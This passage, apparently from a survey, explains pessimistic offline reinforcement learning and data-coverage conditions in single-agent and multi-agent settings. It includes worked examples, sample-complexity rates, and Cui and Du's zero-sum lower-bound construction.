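# Pessimistic off-policy policy optimization and single-policy coverage in multi-agent reinforcement learning

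## Offline learning, games and data coverage

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An agent repeatedly acts, receives a reward and moves to a new situation. The aim is to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act at once, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do.

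Most reinforcement learning algorithms learn by trial and error, which is practical in a simulator but often unacceptable with patients, students or customers. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) use such cases to motivate offline learning, where the algorithm must learn from a fixed dataset that another policy collected and cannot gather more data.

Pessimistic policy optimization improves a policy using data collected by other policies. It judges a policy by a value estimate that, with high probability, is no higher than the true value, so that an action doesn't look best because of a few lucky records. For a single agent, data covering one good policy are enough. With several agents, a team looking for its best joint policy needs different data from rivals looking for an equilibrium. In both cases, the number of joint actions grows exponentially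 with the number of agents.

### One agent

The usual model of the single-agent problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by S states, A actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a) between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ below 1. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so no policy can collect a total discounted reward above 1/(1 − γ). This bound is called the effective horizon, and it equals 100 when γ = 0.99. Many papers instead end the process after H steps and drop the discount, in which case H has roughly the same role as 1/(1 − γ).

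A policy π gives each action a probability π(a | s) in each state. Its value V^π(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onwards. Its Q-function, Q^π(s, a), is the same expectation when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. Q^π is the only function that satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q^π(s′, a′)],

where s′ comes from the transition rule and a′ from π. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever it leads.

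If another function f replaces Q^π in the Bellman equation, the two sides no longer match. The difference at (s, a) is the Bellman error of f, and reducing this error is the main way to estimate Q^π from data. When there are too many states to list, the learner picks f from a restricted class, such as linear functions of some features. Guarantees then usually assume realizability (the class contains Q^π) and completeness (applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any member of the class gives another member). Jiang and Xie point out that enlarging the class can break completeness, which makes it the more awkward assumption.

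One more object does most of the work in the proofs. The occupancy of a policy is the distribution of states and actions that it visits, with later visits discounted:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights sum to one. If a learner uses f to predict the total reward of π, the prediction is off by exactly the average Bellman error of f under the occupancy d^π, divided by 1 − γ. Errors in places that π never visits do not affect the prediction. But the learner can only check Bellman errors where it has data, under a distribution μ that some other policy produced.

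### Several agents

A Markov game extends the MDP to N agents. At each step every agent picks one of its A actions, and the rewards and next state depend on the joint action, which is the list of all the agents' choices. There are A^N joint actions, so ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625. In a cooperative game all agents receive the same reward. In a two-player zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game each agent has its own reward function, with no restriction on how these functions relate. A joint policy is a product policy if the agents randomize independently, and a correlated policy if they act on a shared random signal.

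A central planner can search for a team's highest-value joint policy by treating each joint action as one action of a single large agent, which turns the game into an MDP. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns that this reduction is safe only for such a planner, since it preserves the optimal value but does not specify which of several optimal joint actions each agent will select. In a two-by-two example from *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), two agents each choose action 1 or 2, and both get 2 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. There are two optimal plans, and if the agents follow different ones, their actions match and both get 0.

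When rewards conflict, there may be no joint policy that is best for everyone, and the target becomes an equilibrium. Freeze every policy except agent i's, and agent i faces an ordinary MDP; an optimal policy in that MDP is a best response. A Nash equilibrium is a product policy in which every agent plays a best response to the rest. A coarse correlated equilibrium allows a shared signal and asks only that no agent gains by committing to a different policy before seeing it. Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, measure the distance from either with one formula, the equilibrium gap:

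Gap(π) = max over agents i and replacement policies π_i′ of [V_i(π_i′, π_−i) − V_i(π)],

where π_−i stands for the policies of everyone except i. Cui and Du (2022), in *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus*, add up the agents' possible gains instead of taking the largest. For a product policy the sum is at most N times the maximum, which is worth remembering when comparing bounds for many players. They also give a reason for settling on the weaker equilibrium. By a 2016 lower bound of Rubinstein's, learning a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game can take a number of samples exponential in the number of players, while a polynomial number is enough for a coarse correlated one.

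Finding the best joint policy and finding an equilibrium are different problems even when all agents have the same reward. A team's best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, because no agent can raise a reward that is already at its maximum, but a Nash equilibrium need not be the best joint policy. If each agent in the two-by-two example flips its own coin, the expected reward is 1, and an agent that switches to any other policy still expects 1. The equilibrium gap is therefore zero, even though the team earns only half the achievable reward. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) describes a repeated two-action game with an equilibrium whose cost exceeds the optimum by 2a/(1 − β), where β is the discount factor and the parameter a sets the size of the stakes, so the difference can be arbitrarily large.

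Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Local Optimization Achieves Global Optimality in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also object that earlier convergence proofs for teams of independent learners guarantee only a Nash equilibrium. Their algorithm is a multi-agent form of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that improves a policy in small steps, and they prove that it converges to the best joint policy.

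### What a log covers

Suppose two agents act once, in a single state, and a log holds 1,000 of their joint actions with the resulting rewards. The counts are these:

| | Agent 2: left | Agent 2: middle | Agent 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: left | 50 | 100 | 10 |
| Agent 1: middle | 200 | 400 | 140 |
| Agent 1: right | 25 | 75 | 0 |

With one state and one step, μ is each cell's share of the log, and a policy's occupancy is the probability it gives each cell. If the target is the joint policy in which both agents always go left, it puts all its probability on a cell with 5% of the records. This mismatch between the data and the target is called distribution shift. It is measured by the density ratio, which is occupancy divided by data share, and for this cell the ratio is 1/0.05 = 20.

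Suppose a learned value function is exact everywhere except at (left, left), where it is off by 0.2. Its mean squared error is 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002 over the log but 0.04 under the target policy, which is 20 times as large. This is the worst case, because moving from the data to the target policy multiplies the mean squared error by at most the largest density ratio, here 20. The root mean squared error therefore grows by a factor of at most √20, about 4.5. The largest density ratio is the simplest form of the concentrability coefficient, C.

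On the same log, C is 2.5 for a target policy in which both agents always go middle. If each agent independently picks left or middle with equal probability, the four cells they reach have occupancy 0.25 each, and C is the worst ratio, 0.25/0.05 = 5. If both always go right, C is infinite. An empty cell raises C only if the target policy visits it, because 0/0 counts as zero by convention.

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, set out three conditions on data, which differ in how many policies this ratio has to be finite for. Single-policy coverage asks for it at the target alone. Unilateral coverage asks for it at the target and at every joint policy in which exactly one player departs from the target, where the target is an equilibrium. All-policy coverage asks for it everywhere. With (left, left) as the target, the log above comes out as follows:

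| Condition | Cells that need records | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Single-policy coverage | (left, left) | 20 |
| Unilateral coverage | the left row and the left column, 5 cells | 100 |
| All-policy coverage | all 9 cells | infinite |

The 100 comes from (left, right), which has only ten records. The first two rows would not change if the four cells where both agents depart were empty. Cui and Du show that checking departures to fixed actions is enough, because any randomized departure is a mixture of those.

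For N agents with A actions each, and a target that does not randomize, the three conditions require 1, 1 + N(A − 1) and A^N cells per state the target visits. With ten agents and five actions each, these counts are 1, 41 and 9,765,625. The middle count is somewhat low, though, because equilibria of games often randomize. If both agents in the table's equilibrium randomized between left and middle, departures by one agent would reach eight of the nine cells.

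Single-policy coverage is sufficient for single-agent offline learning, but games require unilateral coverage because whether a strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium depends on what each player would get by deviating from it. Cui and Du proved that no weaker condition is sufficient in zero-sum games. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extend the same condition to learning from human comparisons instead of numerical rewards.

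Coverage concerns occupancies rather than whole trajectories, and the difference matters when there are many steps. Jiang and Xie consider a process with one state and two actions, logged by a policy that picks at random. Over 20 steps, a logged trajectory has about a one in a million chance of matching a given sequence of actions, so a method that reweights whole trajectories has to give a match a weight of about a million. The density ratio of occupancies is only 2.

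The other refinement is that a function class can make coverage easier to satisfy. Zhang and colleagues replace the density ratio with the largest factor by which the mean squared Bellman error of any function in the class can grow from the data distribution to the target distribution. This factor is at most the density ratio and can be much smaller. With linear features, for instance, the data only need to span the feature directions that the target uses, so a cell may count as covered even if it has no records.

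### Offline and off-policy learning

Off-policy learning uses data gathered under one policy to evaluate or improve another, and it may allow new interaction with the environment, whereas offline learning does not. The pessimistic PPO of Zhao and colleagues is off-policy but not offline, for a reason specific to having several agents.

The algorithm updates the agents in a fixed order. To update agent m, it must estimate how good the actions of agents 1 to m are when the remaining agents follow the current policy. Suppose Agent 2's current policy in the table above is always to go right. The log has no record of (right, right), so the algorithm cannot use it to determine how good right is for Agent 1.

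Zhao and colleagues therefore assume a sampling oracle that draws a state from a fixed distribution, accepts any joint action, and returns the reward and next state. The algorithm draws the actions of agents 1 to m from a fixed data distribution, samples the other agents' actions from the current policy, and queries the oracle with the resulting joint action. This oracle is weaker than a full simulator, because the algorithm cannot choose the state, but considerably stronger than a log of past data. Coverage still matters because the fixed distributions may seldom produce the states and actions that the best policy would.

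### Actor, critic and the softmax update

Actor-critic methods alternate between judging a policy and improving it. In round k the critic is an estimate f_k of the current policy's Q-function. The actor is the policy π_k itself, which shifts probability towards the actions that the critic rates highly. The form that most of the theory uses is

π_{k+1}(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s) · exp(η · f_k(s, a)),

where η is a step size. Start with three equally likely actions, critic scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and η = 1. One update moves the probabilities to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A second with the same scores moves them to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

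The new policy exactly maximizes the average critic score minus 1/η times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the old policy, which measures how far the probabilities have moved. This scheme is called mirror descent in optimization theory, and the name "softmax update" comes from the exponential. The KL divergence is not symmetric, and Zhao and colleagues put the new policy first, whereas the original PPO puts the old one first. They describe this change as essential to their guarantees.

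The learner cannot choose π_k by picking the actions that the critic f_k scores highest, because it needs π_k to compute f_k. Mirror descent instead provides a guarantee on average performance. When the critics score the policies, the average advantage of any fixed comparison policy over the policies π_k shrinks in proportion to √(log A / K) over K rounds. This holds for any bounded sequence of critics, even one that an adversary picks.

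This part of the error depends on computing time, not data, and grows slowly with the number of actions. Going from 10 actions to 1,000 triples log A, so reaching the same error takes three times as many rounds. The rest of the error comes from the critic and depends on sample size and coverage.

### How to read a rate

Theorems in this field bound the error after n samples, where the error is either the shortfall from the best policy's value or the equilibrium gap. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 10 times as much data if the error falls as 1/n, 100 times as much if it falls as n^(−1/2), and 1,000 times as much if it falls as n^(−1/3).

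Error bounds in multi-agent results fall with the dataset size n at rates of n^(−1/2), n^(−1/3) and 1/n. Cui and Du's algorithm for zero-sum games has an error of order √(C·S·A·B·H³/n), where C is the unilateral coefficient, S is the number of states, A and B are the numbers of actions for the two players, and H is the horizon. The statistical error of Zhao and colleagues' pessimistic PPO falls as n^(−1/3). *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) achieves a rate of 1/n in zero-sum games whose objective includes a KL penalty.

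Papers often state the number of samples needed for an error ε instead. Chen and colleagues give the single-agent offline requirement as S·C/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, up to logarithmic factors, which corresponds to an error of √(S·C/((1 − γ)³n)) with n samples. Reaching the same error takes five times as much data if C rises from 20 to 100, the difference between the first two rows of the coverage table, and 1,000 times as much if γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

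Methods with the same exponent on n can therefore need very different amounts of data. The trajectory-reweighting method also has an n^(−1/2) rate, but its sample requirement contains a factor exponential in the horizon, about a million in the 20-step example. A stronger standard is the minimax rate, the smallest worst-case error that any algorithm can guarantee over a class of problems. The single-agent bound of Chen and colleagues matches this rate up to logarithmic factors.

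## Single-agent results to 2021: covering one policy instead of all

Until about 2020, most guarantees for offline policy optimization required all-policy coverage. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, list more than a dozen such analyses, including Munos and Szepesvári (2008) and Chen and Jiang (2019). Real logs rarely meet this requirement, because the data must cover even bad policies that nobody would use. A hospital's records, for instance, contain few cases of treatments that its doctors think harmful. Pessimism removed the requirement. By the end of 2021, several papers had proved that data covering one optimal policy are enough and had worked out how many samples are needed.

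### Why an uncorrected critic needs all-policy coverage

Let J(π) be the true value of policy π from the start of the process, and Ĵ(π) a critic's estimate of it. Suppose the learner returns the policy π̂ with the highest estimate. Its shortfall from an optimal policy π* is

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The difference Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂) cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest estimate. The difference J(π*) − Ĵ(π*) is the error in evaluating one fixed policy. Jiang and Xie show that this error is proportional to √(C/n) when the critic is fitted by minimizing Bellman error, where C is the policy's coverage coefficient, so coverage of π* is enough to control it.

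The remaining term, Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂), is the amount by which the critic overestimates the value of the learned policy π̂. This policy depends on the data, so nobody can know in advance which states and actions the data must cover. Requiring the data to cover every policy solves this problem because π̂ is then covered too.

Overrating is also expected. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as an instance of the "optimizer's curse", in which the highest estimate is too high on average even if the estimate for each policy is unbiased. For example, if 100 actions are all worth zero and each has one record with noise of standard deviation 1, the highest of the 100 estimates averages about 2.5.

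Choosing the action with the highest average reward in the data can fail even when most of the data comes from the best action. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, study this in bandits, which are decision problems with one state and one step, where actions are called arms. Suppose the best arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of the others appears in the log only once and happened to give 1, it has the highest average. They prove that for any sample size of 500 or more, there is a bandit in which the best arm supplies about 91% of the data but the arm with the highest average has an expected reward almost 0.3 below the best arm's.

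### Two arms

The remedy is to rank arms by a lower confidence bound instead of an average. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a log contains two arms. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average of N rewards is within √(log(2/δ)/(2N)) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05 this gives:

| | Pulls | Average reward | Margin of error | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
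| Arm 2 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.22 |

A greedy learner picks arm 2 and a pessimistic learner picks arm 1. The pessimistic learner would switch to arm 2 only once that arm had 16 pulls, assuming its average stayed at 0.9. Rashidinejad and colleagues use a slightly wider margin so that the bounds hold for all arms at once, which lowers the two bounds to about 0.55 and 0.16.

Arm 2 may well be the better arm, and then the pessimistic learner has made a mistake. What pessimism provides is a limit on the loss that depends only on how well the log covers the best arm. Let r(a) be an arm's true mean, b(a) its margin of error, a* the best arm and â the arm with the highest lower bound. If all the intervals hold, r(â) is at least the lower bound of â, which is at least the lower bound of a*, which is at least r(a*) − 2b(a*). So

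r(a*) − r(â) ≤ 2b(a*).

If the best arm has 1,000 pulls, the loss is at most about 0.09, or slightly more if the intervals must hold for many arms. The number of rarely pulled arms in the log does not otherwise matter. If the best arm has only four pulls, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. No method can do much then, because four pulls give little information about an arm.

### Subtracting a penalty at every step

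Jin and colleagues extend this argument to problems with H steps. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step. At step h it uses the data to estimate the reward plus the expected value of the next state, subtracts a penalty Γ_h(s, a), and clips the result to the range of possible values to get Q̂_h(s, a). The policy π̂ takes the action with the highest Q̂_h in each state. This highest value becomes V̂_h(s), which the algorithm uses at step h − 1.

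The penalty has to be large enough that, with high probability, the estimate before subtraction is within Γ_h(s, a) of the correct figure for every state, action and step. "Correct" here takes the next step's V̂ as given. The proof then follows one quantity,

e_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + E[V̂_{h+1}(s′)] − Q̂_h(s, a),

which is the Bellman error with its sign reversed. A positive e_h means that the critic underrates the action at that step.

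1. Before subtraction, the estimate is at most Γ_h too high and at most Γ_h too low. Subtracting Γ_h shifts this range, so that 0 ≤ e_h ≤ 2Γ_h everywhere.
2. The true value of π̂ exceeds its estimate V̂_1 by the sum of e_h over the H steps, averaged over the states and actions that π̂ visits. Since e_h is never negative, π̂ is at least as good as the critic's estimate.
3. The value of π* exceeds V̂_1 by at most the sum of e_h averaged over the states and actions that π* visits. It can be less, because π̂ picks the highest Q̂_h and π* may not.
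4. Subtracting one from the other, the shortfall of π̂ is at most the sum under π* minus the sum under π̂. The sum under π̂ is not negative, so dropping it leaves a valid bound.

The result is

V^{π*} − V^{π̂} ≤ 2 · Σ_h E_{π*}[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)],

where the expectation runs over the occupancy of the optimal policy only. Without the penalty, e_h could be anywhere between −Γ_h and Γ_h. The sum under π̂ could then be negative, and subtracting it would add up to Σ_h E_{π̂}[Γ_h] to the shortfall. This extra term is what the older analyses needed all-policy coverage to control. Jin and colleagues call it spurious correlation, because the learned policy and the critic's errors come from the same data.

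The theorem does not assume coverage. It only requires that the recorded rewards and transitions come from the process in question, and whoever collected the data may have chosen actions adaptively or even adversarially. Coverage determines whether the right-hand side of the bound is small. If transitions are deterministic and there are few enough states to list, the right-hand side is a sum over the points on the optimal path, where each point contributes a term proportional to 1/√N and N is the number of records at that point. Extra records elsewhere leave the bound unchanged. The learner can therefore do much better than the policy that collected the data, provided the data include enough visits to the optimal path.

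The argument also does not depend on π* being optimal. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that their algorithm learns a policy that does about as well as the best policy the data cover, even when the data cover no optimal policy.

Jin and colleagues work the bound out for linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a vector φ(s, a) of d known features. The penalty is

Γ_h(s, a) = β · √(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ(s, a)),

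where Λ_h is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the records at step h. The square root is large when φ(s, a) points in a direction with little data. With β of order dH, and data that cover the feature directions of the optimal policy, the error after n episodes is of order d^(3/2)·H²/√n. If the optimal policy's features span only a few dimensions, this improves to d·H²/√n.

They also prove that on the hardest linear problems, every algorithm's error is at least a constant times the same square root, averaged over the optimal policy's occupancy and summed over steps. The upper bound is larger by the factor β, so they describe the method as minimax optimal up to factors of the dimension and horizon. Those factors are not small, since dH is 2,000 when d = 100 and H = 20. Using separate data for each step reduces β to order √d·H but leaves each step with 1/H of the records, which tightens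 the bound overall when H is smaller than d.

### The coefficient C* and the best possible rate

A tabular MDP is a linear MDP with one feature per state-action pair, so its feature dimension is d = SA. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, point out that substituting this dimension into the linear result gives a bound that is worse by a factor of SA than one from a direct analysis. The sharp tabular results use a coefficient C*, which Rashidinejad and colleagues define as the largest density ratio d^{π*}(s, a)/μ(s, a) for a deterministic optimal policy π*.

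C* equals 1 when an optimal policy collected the data. In a one-step problem, it is 1.25 if the logging policy picks the best action 80% of the time, and 10 if it picks uniformly among ten actions. Over many steps, it can be much larger. If every mistake leads off the optimal path permanently, a logging policy that is right 80% of the time stays on the path for 20 steps in about 1.2% of episodes, and C* is about 87. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021) note in *Policy Finetuning* that C* can grow exponentially with the number of steps at which the logging policy acts uniformly at random. Even single-policy coverage can therefore require a lot of data when the horizon is long.

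For discounted problems, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that value iteration with a penalty has an error of order √(S·C*/((1 − γ)⁵n)) after n samples. The algorithm does not need to know C*. Their lower bound has (1 − γ)³ in place of (1 − γ)⁵, so the sample counts in the two bounds differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. They expected that a variance-based penalty and a method for reducing noise in the updates would together remove the difference.

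Xie and colleagues did this for problems with H steps. Their first algorithm uses a Hoeffding penalty, like the one in the two-arm example, and has an error of √(H⁵SC*/n) after n episodes. Two changes each reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of H. One is to base the penalty on the observed variance of the next state's value, which is often far below the worst case assumed in Hoeffding's inequality.

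The other change concerns how the algorithm splits its data. To keep the estimates at different steps independent, the simple version gives each step its own 1/H of the episodes. The improved version first learns a rough reference value function and estimates its next-step average from a third of the data, which all steps share. Only the small difference between the current values and the reference values needs separate data for each step. The error becomes

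√(H³SC*/n).

Their lower bound matches this up to logarithmic factors. The hard problems used to prove it consist of about HS separate bandits. In each bandit, the best arm is one of the first K arms, where K = min(C*, A), and the logging policy picks uniformly among those K. Its choices therefore don't indicate which of the K arms is best, so any learner needs enough data on all of them.

This lower bound also holds for algorithms that can interact with the environment. An online learner that starts from scratch needs about H³SA/ε² episodes to reach error ε, while a learner that uses only the log needs about H³SC*/ε². Xie and colleagues show that in the worst case, no combination of the two improves on the better one by more than constant and logarithmic factors. With 1,000 actions, using a log with C* = 5 reduces the number of episodes needed by a factor of 200, but if C* is above 1,000,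 exploring from scratch needs fewer episodes than using the log.

When the log covers an optimal policy only for the first part of an episode, a hybrid algorithm can explore the later steps online and then learn the earlier ones pessimistically from the log. This beats pure exploration when the uncovered part is short and the coverage coefficient for the covered part is small.

### Why the number of actions drops out

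The rate √(H³SC*/n) has a factor S but no factor A. Yin and Wang's analysis of a simple penalized value iteration shows where it goes. Up to constants and logarithms, their error bound is

H · Σ_h Σ_{s,a} d*_h(s, a) / √(n · μ_h(s, a)),

where d*_h and μ_h are the shares of visits at step h under the optimal policy and in the data. Single-policy coverage means that μ_h(s, a) is at least d*_h(s, a)/C*, so each term of the sum is at most √(C* · d*_h(s, a)/n). A deterministic policy takes one action in each state, which leaves at most S non-zero terms per step. The d*_h(s, a) in these terms sum to one, so their square roots sum to at most √S. Each step then contributes at most √(SC*/n), and with H steps and the factor H in front the total is √(H⁴SC*/n).

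If the optimal policy spread its probability over all A actions, there could be SA non-zero terms, and the bound would contain √(SA) instead of √S. An MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so a single-agent analysis can assume one without loss of generality, but some games have no deterministic equilibrium.

The number of actions still affects the guarantee in two ways. It appears inside the logarithm, because the penalties have to hold for every action at once. It can also enter through C*, which is at least A if the logging policy picks uniformly among all actions. Otherwise, actions that neither the logging policy nor the optimal policy takes often do not weaken the guarantee.

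The same calculation explains the last factor of H, which Yin and Wang's sharper algorithm removes by replacing the H in front of the sum with the standard deviation of the reward plus the value of the next state, at each state and action. Along an episode of the optimal policy, the expected variances add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most H². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality over all HS terms then gives √(H³SC*/n).

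This version of the bound can also be much smaller than the worst case, for example when most states have density ratios far below C*. If transitions and rewards are deterministic, the variances are zero and the error falls as 1/n. Yin and Wang prove a nearly matching lower bound for individual problems, rather than for the hardest problem in a class.

### Logs that are nearly optimal

When C* is close to 1, imitating the logged behavior can rival pessimism. Suppose the best arm of a bandit supplies 80% of the data. Picking the most frequent arm after 100 records then has an expected loss below one billionth, according to a bound by Rashidinejad and colleagues. Their bound on the pessimistic rule's loss shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of records. They also show that no single penalty setting makes the pessimistic rule optimal both for such logs and for logs where the best arm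 is rare.

Copying the most frequent action can fail when there are several states. For any C* between 1 and 2, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a one-step problem with several states in which copying loses at least C* − 1, however large the log. On problems of this type, the pessimistic rule has an error of order √(S(C* − 1)/n) + S/n, which is the best possible up to logarithms. The error rate goes from 1/n to 1/√n as the log gets worse, and the rule does not need C* as an input. For multi-step problems, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved the 1/n rate only when C* is within about 1/n of 1, and conjectured that the same smooth transition holds.

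### Pessimistic Q-learning

The algorithms so far estimate transition probabilities from the whole log. Q-learning, an older and widely used method, keeps only a table of values and adjusts one entry for each recorded transition. *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines whether pessimism also works without a transition model. Its version of Q-learning reads the log once and subtracts a penalty proportional to √(H³/N) at the N-th visit to a state and action. A second version adds periodically updated reference values, for the same purpose as in Xie and colleagues' algorithm.

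Shi and colleagues count individual steps, of which there are H per episode. With n as the number of episodes, the results compare as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Method | Error after n episodes | Error level at which the rate applies |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, Hoeffding penalty (Xie and colleagues) | √(H⁵SC*/n) | any |
| Value iteration, variance penalty and reference values (Xie and colleagues) | √(H³SC*/n) | below 1/H^2.5 |
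| Q-learning with penalty (Shi and colleagues) | √(H⁵SC*/n) | any |
| Q-learning with penalty and reference values (Shi and colleagues) | √(H³SC*/n) | below 1/H |
| Lower bound for C* ≥ 2 (Xie and colleagues) | √(H³SC*/n) | |

At H = 20, going from H⁵ to H³ cuts the data needed by a factor of 400. The last column also matters, because the two sharper methods have a second error term that falls as 1/n but has a higher power of H in front, and it dominates until n is large. For Xie and colleagues' algorithm at H = 20, the H³ rate takes over at an error of about 0.0006 on a total reward of up to 20, which requires roughly 26 billion × SC* episodes. For the Q-learning version, it takes over at an error of 0.05, after roughly 3 million × SC* episodes. The theorems therefore show that these methods are optimal for very large logs, but give weaker guarantees for logs of a realistic size.

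### The rates since 2021

Later work has confirmed these rates in the tabular setting. Chen and colleagues' 2026 upper bound for discounted problems has the same horizon factor as Rashidinejad and colleagues' lower bound, which closes the earlier gap of 1/(1 − γ)².

Other results relax the conditions on the data. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that the density ratio may be infinite on some states and actions that the optimal policy seldom visits, but those visits add an error term. Yin and Wang give a version of their bound that needs no coverage assumption but has an added term for the part of the problem missing from the log, which more data cannot reduce.

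Li and colleagues work with a single long trajectory from an unknown logging policy instead of independent episodes, and with average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. Their estimate is the least pessimistic of those whose chance of being too high shrinks at a chosen exponential rate. However, finding it is NP-hard in general, and the running time of their algorithm grows exponentially with the number of states and actions.

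When a problem has too many states to list, a bound with a factor of S is useless, and visit counts no longer provide a penalty. Jiang and Xie's 2025 survey addresses this case. With linear features and a complete function class, estimating one policy's total value requires data only in the direction of that policy's average feature vector. Making the critic accurate at each state requires broader coverage. Choosing among policies while covering only one of them again requires pessimism. In this setting, pessimism is applied to whole value functions, and their Bellman error on the data determines which ones remain plausible.

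## January 2022: covering an equilibrium is not enough in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, the natural counterpart to covering one optimal policy is covering one Nash equilibrium. In January 2022, Cui and Du proved that with data that cover only an equilibrium, any algorithm can end up far from an equilibrium, no matter how large the dataset is. In general, the data must have unilateral coverage, which means they cover an equilibrium and every strategy pair in which just one player deviates from it. Cui and Du also gave a pessimistic algorithm that can find an approximate equilibrium from data with this coverage.

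### Two games with the same log

The proof uses two games with one state and one step. The maximizer picks a1 or a2, the minimizer picks b1 or b2, and the table gives the reward for each pair of actions.

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a2 | 0 in Game 1, 1 in Game 2 | 0.75 |

The games differ only in the reward for (a2, b1). The log contains only the other three cells, in equal shares, so it is the same in both games. Rewards are deterministic, so after one record of each logged cell, more records add no information.

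The equilibrium of Game 1 is (a1, b1), with a reward of 0.25. The maximizer would get 0 by switching to a2, and the minimizer would raise the reward to 0.5 by switching to b2. The equilibrium of Game 2 is (a2, b2), with a reward of 0.75. The maximizer would get only 0.5 by switching to a1, and the minimizer would raise the reward to 1 by switching to b1. Neither game has another equilibrium. Each equilibrium appears in a third of the records, so its density ratio is 3, which would be small enough for single-agent learning.

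In both games, one player's deviation from the equilibrium leads to the missing cell. The maximizer deviates to a2 in Game 1, and the minimizer deviates to b1 in Game 2.

Cui and Du's equilibrium gap is the sum of the two players' possible gains. In a zero-sum game, this equals the highest reward that any maximizer could get against the proposed minimizer, minus the lowest reward to which any minimizer could hold the proposed maximizer. For some possible outputs, the gaps are:

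| Proposed policies | Gap in Game 1 | Gap in Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (a1, b1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| (a2, b2) | 0.75 | 0 |
| (a1, b2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (a2, b1) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Each player flips a coin | 0.25 | 0.25 |

No output has a gap below 0.25 in both games. Let p be the probability that the proposed maximizer policy plays a1, and let q be the probability that the proposed minimizer policy plays b1.

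- In Game 1, a maximizer who plays a1 gets 0.5 − 0.25q against the proposed minimizer, and a minimizer who plays b1 holds the proposed maximizer to 0.25p. The gap is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.25(p + q).
- In Game 2, a maximizer who plays a2 gets 0.75 + 0.25q, and a minimizer who plays b2 holds the proposed maximizer to 0.75 − 0.25p. The gap is therefore at least 0.25(p + q).

The two lower bounds add up to 0.5 for every p and q, so at least one of the gaps is 0.25 or more. An algorithm that picks its output at random does no better, because the same inequality holds on average.

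When a single agent's log lacks an action, the agent may miss a better one, but the values of the logged actions don't depend on the missing reward. In a zero-sum game, they do. In the log, a2 earns 0.75 against b2, but whether a2 is a good choice depends on its reward if the opponent responds with b1, which was not logged. A team with a common reward doesn't have this problem, since no member would choose b1 to hurt the others.

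### What the theorem rules out

The theorem is a worst-case statement about a class of problems, but later papers often cite it in a stronger form. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, for example, describes unilateral coverage as necessary for any meaningful guarantee in zero-sum games, and *Beyond Pessimism* calls it necessary for solving them.

Each problem in the class consists of a one-step game and a policy that collects the data. At most one departure to a fixed action may be missing from the data, and every other departure must have a density ratio of at most 2A + 2B, where A and B are the numbers of actions available to the two players. For every algorithm, some problem in the class has a gap of at least 0.25, regardless of the sample size. In the two games above, the density ratio is 3, below the limit of 8.

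Different algorithms fail in different games. An algorithm that always returns (a1, b1), for example, is right in Game 1. Some games can be solved with certainty without unilateral coverage. Suppose rewards cannot exceed 1, and the log shows that a1 earns 1 against both b1 and b2. Then (a1, b1) is an equilibrium regardless of what a2 would earn, so an algorithm can identify it without any records of a2.

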